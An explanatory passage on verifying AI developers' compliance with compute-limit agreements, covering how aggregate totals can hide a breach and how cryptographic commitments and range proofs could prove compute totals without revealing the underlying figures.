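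An industry total shows how fast the field is growing, but if there are only a few developers, it reveals as much about each as published tax revenue would. A total across many developers can hide one that is expanding while the others cut back. Suppose five developers each use 100 units of compute and agree to use less. Four drop to 80 and the fifth rises to 140. The total falls from 500 to 460, so the agreement appears to be working even though the fifth developer has broken it.

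An authority that saw all five developers' returns could tell if one had broken the limit, and could announce the breach without naming the developer. The four that had complied would not know which rival was responsible. With only two developers, the one that had complied would know it was the other. The authority would also have to decide in advance what counted as slowing down, because a developer could stay within a limit on total compute while moving chips from serving customers to training.

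**Cryptographic proof.** A developer can prove something about its compute without showing anyone the figures behind it. It starts with a commitment, the mathematical version of a sealed envelope. A common type is

C = g^x × h^r (mod p)

Here x is the figure, r is a random number that the developer keeps secret, and g, h and p are public numbers. The random number prevents anyone from working out x from C. The developer also can't change x later, because finding a different x and r that give the same C would take far too long.

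Multiplying two of these commitments adds the figures inside them:

(g^x₁ × h^r₁) × (g^x₂ × h^r₂) = g^(x₁ + x₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

Suppose a developer uses 120, 90 and 150 million chip-hours at three suppliers and publishes a commitment for each figure. If it also reveals the sum of its random numbers, anyone can multiply the three commitments and confirm that the total is 360 million, without learning how much came from each supplier. With a range proof, the developer could show that the total was below a limit of 400 million without revealing the total itself. The regulator would then hold no secret usage figures that outsiders could steal or staff could take to their next employer.

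This part of the technology is mature. Cryptographers have used such commitments since the early 1990s, and some cryptocurrencies use them to hide the size of payments. But the mathematics proves only that the developer added its figures correctly, not that the figures are true. Suppliers could sign the figures from their billing records today, but a developer that owns its data centres would need tamper-proof meters on its chips, which are still at the research stage. Proving what the chips were doing is harder still, because a mathematical proof of every step in a large training run would take far more computing than the run itself.

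Such proofs would be most useful between developers in different countries, since an American company is unlikely to send its compute figures to a Chinese regulator, or a Chinese company to an American one. Each side would still need evidence from chip makers' sales records, satellite images or inspectors that the other had no uncounted data centres. Smuggled chips would not appear in the sales records.
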